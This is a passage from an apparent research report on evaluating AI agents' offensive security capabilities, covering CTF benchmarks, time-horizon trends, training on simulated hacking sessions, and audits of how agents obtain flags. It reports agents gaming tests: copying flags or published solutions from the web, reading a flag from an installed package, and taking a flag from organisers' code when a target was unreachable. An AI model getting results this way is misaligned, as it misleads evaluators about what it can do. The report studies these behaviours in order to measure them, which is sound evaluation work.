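The choice of challenges may also understate the value of vision. All 36 come from collections that other researchers had already used to test text-based agents, so many probably do not require vision. CTFAgent solved both web challenges in InterCode-CTF using text alone, but it solved none of the web challenges in the NYU set.

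The study of failed runs is better evidence for Ren and colleagues' conclusion, since an agent that reads a clue and then ignores it has not failed to perceive it. However, they describe many failures only as a "meaningless loop" or an uncorrected navigation error, and either could result from misreading a page or clicking in the wrong place. Perception may well have been a secondary problem for these models on these challenges, but the results do not show that vision makes no difference. All six models also predate 2026.

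### General screen operation in late 2026

Newer models are much better at operating computers through the screen. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 everyday and professional computer tasks, such as updating a budget or editing a document. Each of six platforms had 48 tasks, and the other 12 tasks involved both a desktop computer and a phone. The agents received only screenshots, and a program checked whether the final files and records were correct. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the three best models and of people with basic computer skills.

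| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Average of the seven rows | 77.3 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 58.6 |

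Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest average because the 12 desktop-and-phone tasks count as much as the 48 tasks on each of the other platforms. GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks, 201 to 200.

This is only indirect evidence about security. HackWorld's agents used a Linux desktop, and the best models now do better than ordinary users on Linux. Difficulty controlling the screen is therefore less likely to stop a 2026 agent on a test like HackWorld, but nobody appears to have repeated that test with these models. Security staff also use Windows and macOS, where the same models do considerably worse than people.

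A few OS-Omni tasks involve Wireshark, a graphical program for inspecting network traffic. In one, the agent must filter a traffic recording and save the matches to a new file. The instructions specify the filter, whereas an investigator would first have to decide what to look for. Shen and colleagues also report that agents tend to select the wrong item or misread text on crowded screens, including displays of network traffic. In a trial on a university's live network, agents were also weak at graphical tasks.

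OS-Omni can also provide accessibility trees, but Shen and colleagues did not use them in these tests because some programs have incomplete trees or none. The results therefore do not show whether screenshots work better than trees. On Windows, the instructions also banned the command line. A security agent would normally have one and could use it to avoid many of the clicks that these agents got wrong.

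### Comparisons with and without images

A limited search found no 2026 experiment that gave the same agent the same hacking tasks with and without images. The closest designs come from other kinds of work.

*Mr.LHDR* (2026) is a good example of a controlled comparison, although its tasks are general research questions. Qwen3-VL-235B answered every question once with its image and once without, under the same wording and marking scheme. With images, its score for the supporting chain of evidence rose from 26.9% to 39.3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 6.9 to 18.3 points. The share of correct final answers rose from 3.9% to 7.8%. The size of these gains depends on how many questions need their image, so it does not carry over to security tasks.

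*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as targets of fraud. Each agent managed a simulated user's money and personal information while another model tried to trick it. The attacker's success rate rose from 19.9% with text alone to 29.2% when it could also use forged images, documents, websites and videos, even though the agents checked more of the claims.

The increase shows that accepting more kinds of input can make an agent easier to deceive, but it does not isolate the effect of vision, because the forgeries added false evidence as well as pictures. A hacking agent could face a similar risk, because the owner of the system it attacks controls much of what the agent sees on screen.

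To measure how much vision helps in hacking, testers could give one model the same challenges with a command line alone, with an accessibility tree added, and with screenshots added. They would also need to label each challenge in advance by whether it contains information that only a picture shows. If screenshots raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, testers would need about 390 runs per setting, or 11 runs of each of 36 challenges, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

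### Reading security documents

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) includes a controlled comparison of documents given to models as page images and as extracted text. The documents were reports on attackers and their methods from the security company CrowdStrike and American government agencies, and the models answered multiple-choice questions about each one.

Models that accept images answered 43–53% of the questions correctly when given page images. Scores were five to ten percentage points higher with extracted text. Each question had up to six options and could have several right answers, and a response counted as correct only if it included all the right options and no wrong ones. Random guessing on a six-option question would succeed less than 2% of the time, because there are 63 ways to choose at least one option.

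For these reports, reading the text directly helped the models more than seeing the diagrams and layout. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones may read page images more accurately. Language models also drafted the questions, which may have favoured facts stated in the text. The result does not apply directly to scanned documents, because character-recognition software makes mistakes when it extracts the text.

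A system can also use text and images together. *MM-AttacKG* (2025) describes one that separates threat reports into text and images, then combines information from both into a diagram of the attack. Its developers first had to remove many irrelevant, unclear or incomplete images, so giving an agent every image in a report could waste tokens.

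## How much of the gain lies in the model itself

Reasoning settings, token budgets, harnesses and input types all change what an agent can do with the same model. To isolate the model's contribution, an experiment would keep the budget and harness the same and change only the model. AISI has come closest to doing this over several years, and it still found a large improvement. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, models have gone from failing more than nine in ten of its apprentice-level security tasks to solving most of them. It is less clear whether the improvement came from training on security tasks or from better coding and reasoning in general.

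### AISI's fixed-budget series

AISI calls its CTF-style tasks the narrow suite because each one tests a specific skill on a self-contained target. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time. The last two columns describe the charts in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

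| Level | Experience a person would usually need | Tasks | Models in the chart | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security | 18 | GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 | GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | August 2025 onwards | 50 million |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | August 2025 onwards | 50 million |

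The success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved more than 85%.

No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time in runs of 50 million tokens, so that result is not part of the fixed-budget series. But long tasks do not always need the larger budget. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview had 2.5 million tokens and solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt. Each task would take an expert at least eight hours.

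A fixed token budget does not completely isolate the model's contribution. Newer models write extended reasoning within the budget, so gains from reasoning count as gains in the model. They also use fewer tokens on the same task, so a limit that cut off an older model may leave a newer one with plenty to spare. AISI describes its harness as simple but does not say in its posts whether it has changed since GPT-3.5 Turbo. Contamination could also add to the gain, although many of the tasks are private.

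### How researchers fit a time horizon

A success rate depends on which tasks a test contains. A time horizon instead gives the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

The method comes from exam design, as Peters explains in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). Exam designers model a student's chance of answering correctly as a function of the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. METR replaced difficulty with the logarithm of human time. The probability that a model succeeds on a task that takes a person time *t* is then

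*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(ln *h* − ln *t*))) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1. The 50% horizon is *h*, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *k* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The researcher finds the values of *h* and *k* that best match the model's successes and failures.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths. The last column shows the values of a curve with *h* = 80 minutes and *k* = 1.

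| Human time | Successes in 20 attempts | Probability on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 19 | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 16 | 80% |
| 80 minutes | 10 | 50% |
| 320 minutes | 4 | 20% |

The 50% horizon is 80 minutes and the 80% horizon is 20 minutes. The 80% horizon equals *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*), so it depends on the slope *k* as well as on the 50% horizon *h*. With *k* = 0.5, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of only five minutes.

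If a model released ten months later had an 80% horizon of 80 minutes, the horizon would have doubled twice and the doubling time would be five months. With more models, AISI fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best model at each date.

### AISI's doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn, so it does not depend on any single model.

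Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. They come from different companies, so one developer's methods cannot explain the whole jump. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single break from the old one.

Its tasks could not settle the question either, because the longest takes an expert only 12 hours. A logistic curve can show where success falls off only if models fail some tasks, and these models hardly failed. With the slope from the example above, a model with an 80% horizon of 100 hours would solve a 12-hour task 97% of the time, and one with an 80% horizon of 1,000 hours would solve it 99.7% of the time. Telling these models apart could take hundreds of attempts, and the result would still depend on the curve having the right shape beyond 12 hours. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for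 them.

Removing the 2.5-million-token limit makes the problem worse, because success rates become too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The measure therefore depends partly on the limit, even though the limit makes the newest models look less capable than they are.

By December 2026, AISI was judging progress partly by a harder simulated network. It called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI did not give a new doubling time with this judgement.

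### Independent estimates

The first independent estimate, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, July 2025), also found rapid growth. Across five public test sets, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months and reached six minutes for the best models. Peters funded the project himself, gave models one attempt per task, and allowed at most 25 tool calls on the CTF tasks. He estimated most of the human times with AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions.

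Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, did a similar study in 2026 with 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

The doubling times are similar, but the horizons are not comparable. Going from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours in early 2026 would take almost five doublings in about eight months, or one every seven weeks, which is faster than either study found. Peters based many of his human times on the fastest teams in elite competitions, which makes tasks look shorter and lowers the horizon. His agents were also allowed fewer actions.

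AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks also imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This agreement on growth is better evidence, because a consistent error in human completion times would shift every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged.

### Training on simulated hacking sessions

A new model may do better because its developer trained it on security tasks. In two projects, researchers at Monash University and Amazon measured the effect of such training by comparing open-weight models before and after it. Anyone can download and retrain these models.

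For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted records of agents solving CTF challenges, but most old challenges no longer run. They instead used writeups, the solutions that contestants publish after a competition. They collected 6,188 writeups covering 4,610 challenges and left out the competitions in their test sets.

Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 then acted out each challenge:

1. One copy played a contestant. It saw the challenge description and wrote commands, without access to the writeup or flag.
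2. The other played the computer. It had the writeup and flag, and it invented a plausible output for each command.
3. If the contestant got stuck, the computer's reply could include a short hint.
4. A session entered the training data only if it ended with the right flag and passed checks on its format and its match with the writeup.

This produced 9,464 usable sessions without running any real target. Zhuo and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the text of good examples. The model does not have to attempt the problems itself, as it does in the reinforcement learning described earlier.

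### Training on working challenges

The second project, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used 658 challenges that still run, taken from an archive at Arizona State University. An automated system built a container for each one in about half a second. In repeated tests, 98% of the containers worked every time.

DeepSeek-V3 and another open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of the challenges. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two successful runs of each challenge, 486 in total, so that easy challenges would not dominate the data. When a writeup was available, they gave it to the models as a hint, and they removed the hints from the recorded runs before training. They also changed details such as file paths and port numbers between attempts, which raised the number of challenges Qwen3-Coder solved in four attempts from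 169 to 211.

Both projects trained Qwen3 models and tested them on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, using the same harness and a limit of 40 turns. The table shows the number of challenges solved, calculated from the published percentages. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Extra training | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF Bench (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) | Total (of 323) |
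|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 38 | 3 | 2 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B | CTF-Dojo | 49 | 8 | 4 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cyber-Zero | 59 | 12 | 4 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 55 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Qwen3-14B | CTF-Dojo | 65 | 11 | 7 | 83 |
| Qwen3-14B | Cyber-Zero | 67 | 19 | 8 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | CTF-Dojo | 76 | 20 | 7 | 103 |
| Qwen3-32B | Cyber-Zero | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 |

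Training helped every model on every test set. With Cyber-Zero, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the untrained model four times its size. CTF-Dojo came close to Cyber-Zero's results with about a twentieth as many examples, perhaps because its examples came from runs against working targets. But the two projects also used different challenges and teaching models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the working targets helped.

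The largest Cyber-Zero model beat DeepSeek-V3, which had generated all its training data, by 108 to 98. On the NYU set, the Cyber-Zero model solved more than twice as many challenges as DeepSeek-V3. The hints probably explain this, since they let DeepSeek-V3 complete sessions that it could not have completed without them.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that the training taught general security reasoning, because the test competitions were not in the training data. The variety of the data seems to matter. When they trained the 14-billion-parameter model on only 10% of the challenges, it scored slightly below its untrained version on InterCode-CTF.

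However, the simulated sessions used the same command format as the test harness, so some of the gain may come from learning to work with that harness. All three test sets are also CTF challenges, and neither project tested its models on networks or software outside competitions. The results therefore support only transfer from one CTF competition to another.

### General or security-specific training

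The Cyber-Zero experiment also included models that other researchers had trained to fix software bugs. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 41 challenges, while a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 75. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that software skills do not transfer to security.

Their own results suggest a narrower conclusion. They found from the smaller model's runs that it could not follow the instructions, probably because it had overfitted to software tasks. After Cyber-Zero training, it solved 54 challenges, as many as the general 7-billion-parameter model with the same training. Its software training had given it no lasting advantage, but its initial score of zero mostly reflected a failure to use the harness.

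Broader training appears to have helped the leading models. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models 18 months earlier struggled with basic logic, had limited coding ability and lacked reasoning depth. If those weaknesses caused the models to fail at security tasks, fixing them would improve security scores even without security training. The similar doubling times for software and security tasks are consistent with this explanation, but they would also be consistent with developers training more heavily on both.

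The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a mix of security, mathematics and instruction-following examples. The model improved on security tasks and on benchmarks that the training data did not cover. Because the examples were mixed, the result does not show which kind produced the gains.

A limited search found no statement from a leading developer that separates these causes for its own models. The direct test would be to train copies of one model, each on a different kind of data (security, coding or mathematics) but in equal amounts, then give them all the same security tasks. Only the developers of leading models could run this test on them.

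### Whether the gains are even

A model can improve greatly at one security skill and little at another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack.

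The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so spending on the search also rose. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms.

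*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, April 2026) also found uneven performance on a new set of CTF challenges. The best agent completed 35% of the intermediate steps on average. Agents did best on common types of challenge and worst when they had to discover something unusual or adapt over a long task.

Open-weight models offer another way to check, because their developers may have improved some skills faster than others. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of the narrow suite. On a simulated company network, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow suite, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading security model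 even at release. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

The overall gap of four to seven months is smaller than the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. The gap would be different if the models were compared at equal cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so more than 40 runs of V4-Pro would cost the same as one run of Opus.

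The gap looks much wider in exploit development. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes tests on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Agents get credit for intermediate steps toward the final goal of running any code they choose on the target.

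| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit score, with partial credit | 24% | 32% | Not given in the text |
| Flaws fully exploited (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed on the simulated network (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got more than half as far as the leaders on the network but never completed an exploit. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because an agent that lacks the skill for the last step scores zero, however well it did on the earlier steps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the gap, but the assessment did not test this.

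The closed models in this comparison are also newer than the ones GLM-5.2 matched on the narrow suite. To show that open-weight models lag particularly in exploit development, testers would have to compare GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on the same 41 flaws. If Opus 4.6 also completed exploits for almost none of them, the gap would be due to the models' age, and newer open-weight models might close it within months.

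## Whether success carries over to unseen challenges and real software

Most of the tests described so far treat a captured flag as proof that the agent has the skill the challenge calls for. This is usually right, but *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,056 captured flags and could not confirm that the agent had solved the challenge in about one in six cases. Recent agents solve many challenges that are too new to be in their training data, and the best can reproduce most of the known flaws in a large collection of real programs. Far fewer models can turn a flaw in well-protected software into a working attack.

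### How an agent can get a flag

An agent working on Dynastic, the letter-shifting cipher, could get the flag in several ways:

- Intended solution: it reads the encryption program, works out the rule and reverses it.
- Recall: its training data contained the flag or a solution (contamination), and it repeats what it remembers.
- Look-up: it searches the web during the run and finds a published solution.
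- Shortcut: it finds the flag somewhere the author did not mean to leave it, such as a leftover file.

An agent earns the same score whether it looks up a solution, uses a shortcut or recalls the solution from training, but each problem needs a different remedy. Testers can prevent look-ups by cutting off internet access and remove shortcuts by repairing the test environment. They cannot remove a solution from a model's memory, so they have to use challenges written after its training ended, though these can still contain shortcuts.

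### Old challenges and live ones

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested two agent systems, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on old and new challenges, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. They solved 14.4% of 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% of all the challenges in five live competitions in 2025.

Contamination could explain the gap, because the NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023 and all three models' training data runs to 2024 or later. The live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues could compare difficulty only through the website CTFtime's ratings of whole competitions, and they say they cannot separate the two causes. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so a contaminated test may still rank models correctly even if it overstates their abilities.

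In another experiment, D-CIPHER was instructed not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This suggests that memory contributed to the original score, but the instruction may also have reduced the models' use of general security knowledge. A model may not be able to identify which of its ideas come from a remembered solution.

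The evidence that agents look up answers is more direct. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on the NYU set rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. If these rates cover all three models, the agent solved 62 more challenges out of 540. The logs contain 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied a flag from a website in 63 of them and followed a published solution in the other eight. Looking up answers could therefore account for the whole gain. In one run, the agent installed a software package published with the test set and read the flag from it.

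Searching the web is a normal part of solving a CTF challenge, for human contestants as well as agents. It is a problem only on old challenges, where a search can return the answer.

### Auditing the record of each run

A success rate cannot show how an agent got a particular flag, but the record of its commands often can. Milner and colleagues built an auditing system called CTF-ABACUS that works in four steps:

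1. It puts the agent's commands and their outputs in order.
2. A language model labels each command by its purpose, such as gathering information or attacking the target.
3. The system finds where the flag first appeared and checks whether an attack on the target came before it.
4. If the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, a person decides where it came from.

They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four test sets. Three models came from American companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2). All six ran in D-CIPHER with a limit of $3 per attempt. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every run separately to guard against bias towards a judge's own model family. The results below use Claude's labels, and some counts are calculated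 from published percentages.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It attacked the target, and then the flag appeared | 770 | 72.9% |
| It worked the flag out in its reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target revealed the flag without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| It remembered the flag or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| It guessed the flag, the set-up leaked it, or the source was unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

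The last three rows make up the 16.2% of flags without a confirmed solution. Nearly all of these were exposed flags, and few were recalled or looked up. An agent that works out a flag in its reasoning has arguably solved the challenge, especially if the challenge is a simple cipher like Dynastic.

The unsupported share ranged across test sets from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small collection of CTF challenges, to 31.0% on Cybench. The Cybench figure may partly reflect problems with this set-up. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server, so it found the solution and flag in the competition organisers' public code repository. Another copy of Cybench with working servers might give a much lower figure.

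Counting only flags that followed an executed attack lowered each model's score by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. Milner and colleagues give these figures as percentages, but 27.1% of all flags lacked an executed attack, so the figures fit the other results only as percentage points. The stricter count also changed the models' order, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the two sets of scores. Since every model lost a similar amount, the order probably changed because their scores were close to begin with.

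The labels are fairly reliable. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the system's verdict. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solutions and 86.7% of the cases without a demonstrated attack. An unsupported flag does not prove that the agent lacked the skill to carry out the intended attack, because an agent that finds the flag by accident has no reason to try that attack.

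Whether a challenge tests the intended skill can depend on which agent attempts it. Of the 196 challenges on which agents captured at least one flag, 40.3% had some captures that followed an attack and others that did not. Testers would therefore have to check individual runs, because removing a few faulty challenges would not solve the problem.

### Rewriting a challenge without changing its solution

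Honarvar and colleagues tested whether agents depend on a challenge looking familiar. They took 16 challenges written in Python, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, and automatically produced 23 altered versions of each. The altered programs behave exactly like the originals, so the same solution still works. Nine models attempted every version five times, and four of them also did so with high reasoning effort.

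| Change to the program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| One kind of redundant code (loops, conditions or functions) | 88.5–95.1% |
| All the added code and comments together | 64.0% |
| All the additions, plus new names | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation, alone or with other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

Obfuscation here means using a tool to rename everything in the program, encrypt its text and compress its code. The success rates after obfuscation overstate the models' ability, because agents can solve three of the 16 challenges by running the supplied program, however unreadable its code is. These three contribute about 19 percentage points to the success rates, so the success rate on the other 13 was only about 5–12%.

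The agents made 8,776 tool calls across all runs on the versions with the combined additions, against 4,440 on the originals, and they searched the files for keywords far more often. High reasoning effort made little difference. It helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and hardly affected Kimi K2.

Almost all failures (97.9%) came from reaching the 200,000-token limit, and only 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. The harder versions therefore took more work than the limit allowed. The agents might have solved more of them with the tens of millions of tokens that other testers now allow, but Honarvar and colleagues did not test this.

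Success on the renamed versions shows that the agents could follow the code without familiar names. It does not rule out memorisation, because the solution is unchanged and a model that remembers the method can still apply it. A model that had memorised the flag itself could have submitted it even when the code was unreadable, so the failures after obfuscation suggest that the agents usually had to read the code.

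The experiment also provides little evidence about harder challenges. Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that earlier models could already solve reliably, because they would have learned nothing from making an unsolved challenge more complicated.

### Less familiar tasks in DeepRed

On the DeepRed benchmark, the best agent completed 35% of the intermediate steps, and agents struggled when a task departed from the usual pattern. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took ten virtual machines from a public practice site and gave the agent a separate machine with the usual security tools. They divided each published solution into checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining administrator access, and used a language model to judge from a summary of each run which checkpoints the agent had reached.

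GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35%, and the other nine models completed between 5% and 22%. Agents did best on machines where a common website flaw led to a standard way of gaining more control. They did worst on a machine where they had to find hidden files by trying many possible names and then recover a login key. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, many repeated failed commands or started again without saving what they had learned.

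These machines have unfamiliar elements, but they are not a clean test of unseen challenges because all ten have public solutions. Filters removed the solutions from the agents' web searches. Any contamination should have raised the scores, so it cannot explain why they were low. A better explanation is that, to control costs, Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out the most expensive models and stopped every run after 60 steps. Their results therefore do not show what the strongest agents could do in 2026.

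### Live competitions in 2026

Competition challenges have no public solutions, at least until the competition ends. For *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) followed several competitions in the 2025–26 season, sometimes as players. They report that language models solved all but one of the binary exploitation challenges in the 2026 qualifiers for DiceCTF, an event known for hard problems. The exception was a difficult challenge about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

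At another competition, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The remaining three had unusual physical or social requirements:

- One was about eight gigabytes in size, so the organisers had to hand it out on physical media.
- Another was a video game on a console that someone had to play by hand.
- The last required contestants to trick the organisers in person.

These results come from observing competitions, not from controlled tests. Skilled people often chose what the agents worked on and corrected them, so the results do not show what an agent can do alone. Budgets could also be very large, and one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on models at a single event. But Macaulay and colleagues also describe their own agent, which started a separate solver for each challenge in a beginners' competition and solved 20 of them in under ten minutes.

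Their summary of what agents could and could not do by mid-2026 combines these observations with published tests.

| Category | Usually within reach | Still difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Well-known attacks, adapted to the details of the challenge | Advanced mathematics, and flaws that require deriving a new relationship |
| Web | Common, well-documented flaws | Mistakes in one site's own business rules, flaws that depend on exact timing, and heavily disguised page code |
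| Binary exploitation | Most standard memory flaws, and many browser challenges | The hardest kernel challenges, and software with little public documentation |

Most of the difficult tasks have no close public precedent. A live challenge is new, but the technique that solves it may appear in hundreds of older solutions. Success in a live competition therefore shows that the agent did not memorise the flag, but not that it can invent a new kind of attack. Macaulay and colleagues expect the boundary between familiar and new techniques to keep moving, because each published solution may become training data.

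The live results and the earlier results on 30 web challenges without public solutions make it unlikely that recent agents succeed mostly by recalling memorised flags. Memorisation could still inflate scores on old test sets, especially for the 2024 and 2025 models that Lee and colleagues tested.

### Why Cybench no longer ranks the best models

Cybench is saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it. In the cost comparison by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.1% of its runs across 39 of the 40 tasks.

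Differences at this level mean very little, because they amount to one or two tasks. The last few failures may also come from faulty tasks or from refusals, which can lower a strong model's score, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

How a test is set up can matter more than any of this. Milner and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, and the median success rate on Cybench across their six models was only 36%. A Cybench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the harness, budget and number of refusals.

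Saturation can also hide large differences in ability. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them. Mythos Preview's advantage in building exploits became clear only on harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Scores can also bunch together below 100%. On Vals AI's test of finding and patching bugs, the fifth-ranked model scored 76.25% and the twenty-second scored 70.42%. Testers can still use Cybench to check whether a small or cheap model has basic skills, but they need harder tasks to compare the leading models.

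### Reproducing known flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can reproduce a known flaw by creating an input that triggers it. It uses 1,507 flaws already found and fixed in 188 open-source projects. All of them involve a program misusing its memory, and they come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs.

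The input has to cause a memory error in the version of the program before the fix and none in the version after it. An agent therefore gets no credit for an unrelated crash that happens in both versions. The test has four levels of help:

- Level 0: only the program's source code.
- Level 1: a written description of the flaw as well. This is the main test.
- Level 2: a record of where the program crashed as well.
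- Level 3: the fix and the repaired program as well.

In the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws without extended reasoning. GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% without it and 22.0% with it. Scores have since risen quickly. Notes on Anthropic's *CyberGym* results list scores of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task.

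Different harnesses and budgets may account for some of the increase. Contamination may also have contributed, because all the flaws were public by April 2025 and the newer models' training data may include the fixes or discussions of them.

Previously unknown flaws are better evidence of transfer to real software, because agents cannot have memorised them. Wang and colleagues found 34 such flaws with agents from 2025, about 25 of them in an open-ended search of 431 projects. That yield is modest, but the agents were much weaker than today's.

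Reproducing a flaw is useful and takes human experts about five hours on average. But an input that crashes a program does not give an attacker control of it.

### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets between those two points. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw. The agent receives a short description and the fix, so it does not have to find the flaw. It has 300 turns to get as far as it can against a version of V8 with its normal protections on.

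The main obstacle is V8's sandbox, which confines the damage from a flaw to one region of memory. An attacker has to gain control of memory inside that region, then escape it. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model used to reach each stage in the best of three runs. The other five publicly available models did not escape the sandbox either.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
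|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code that the fix changed | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
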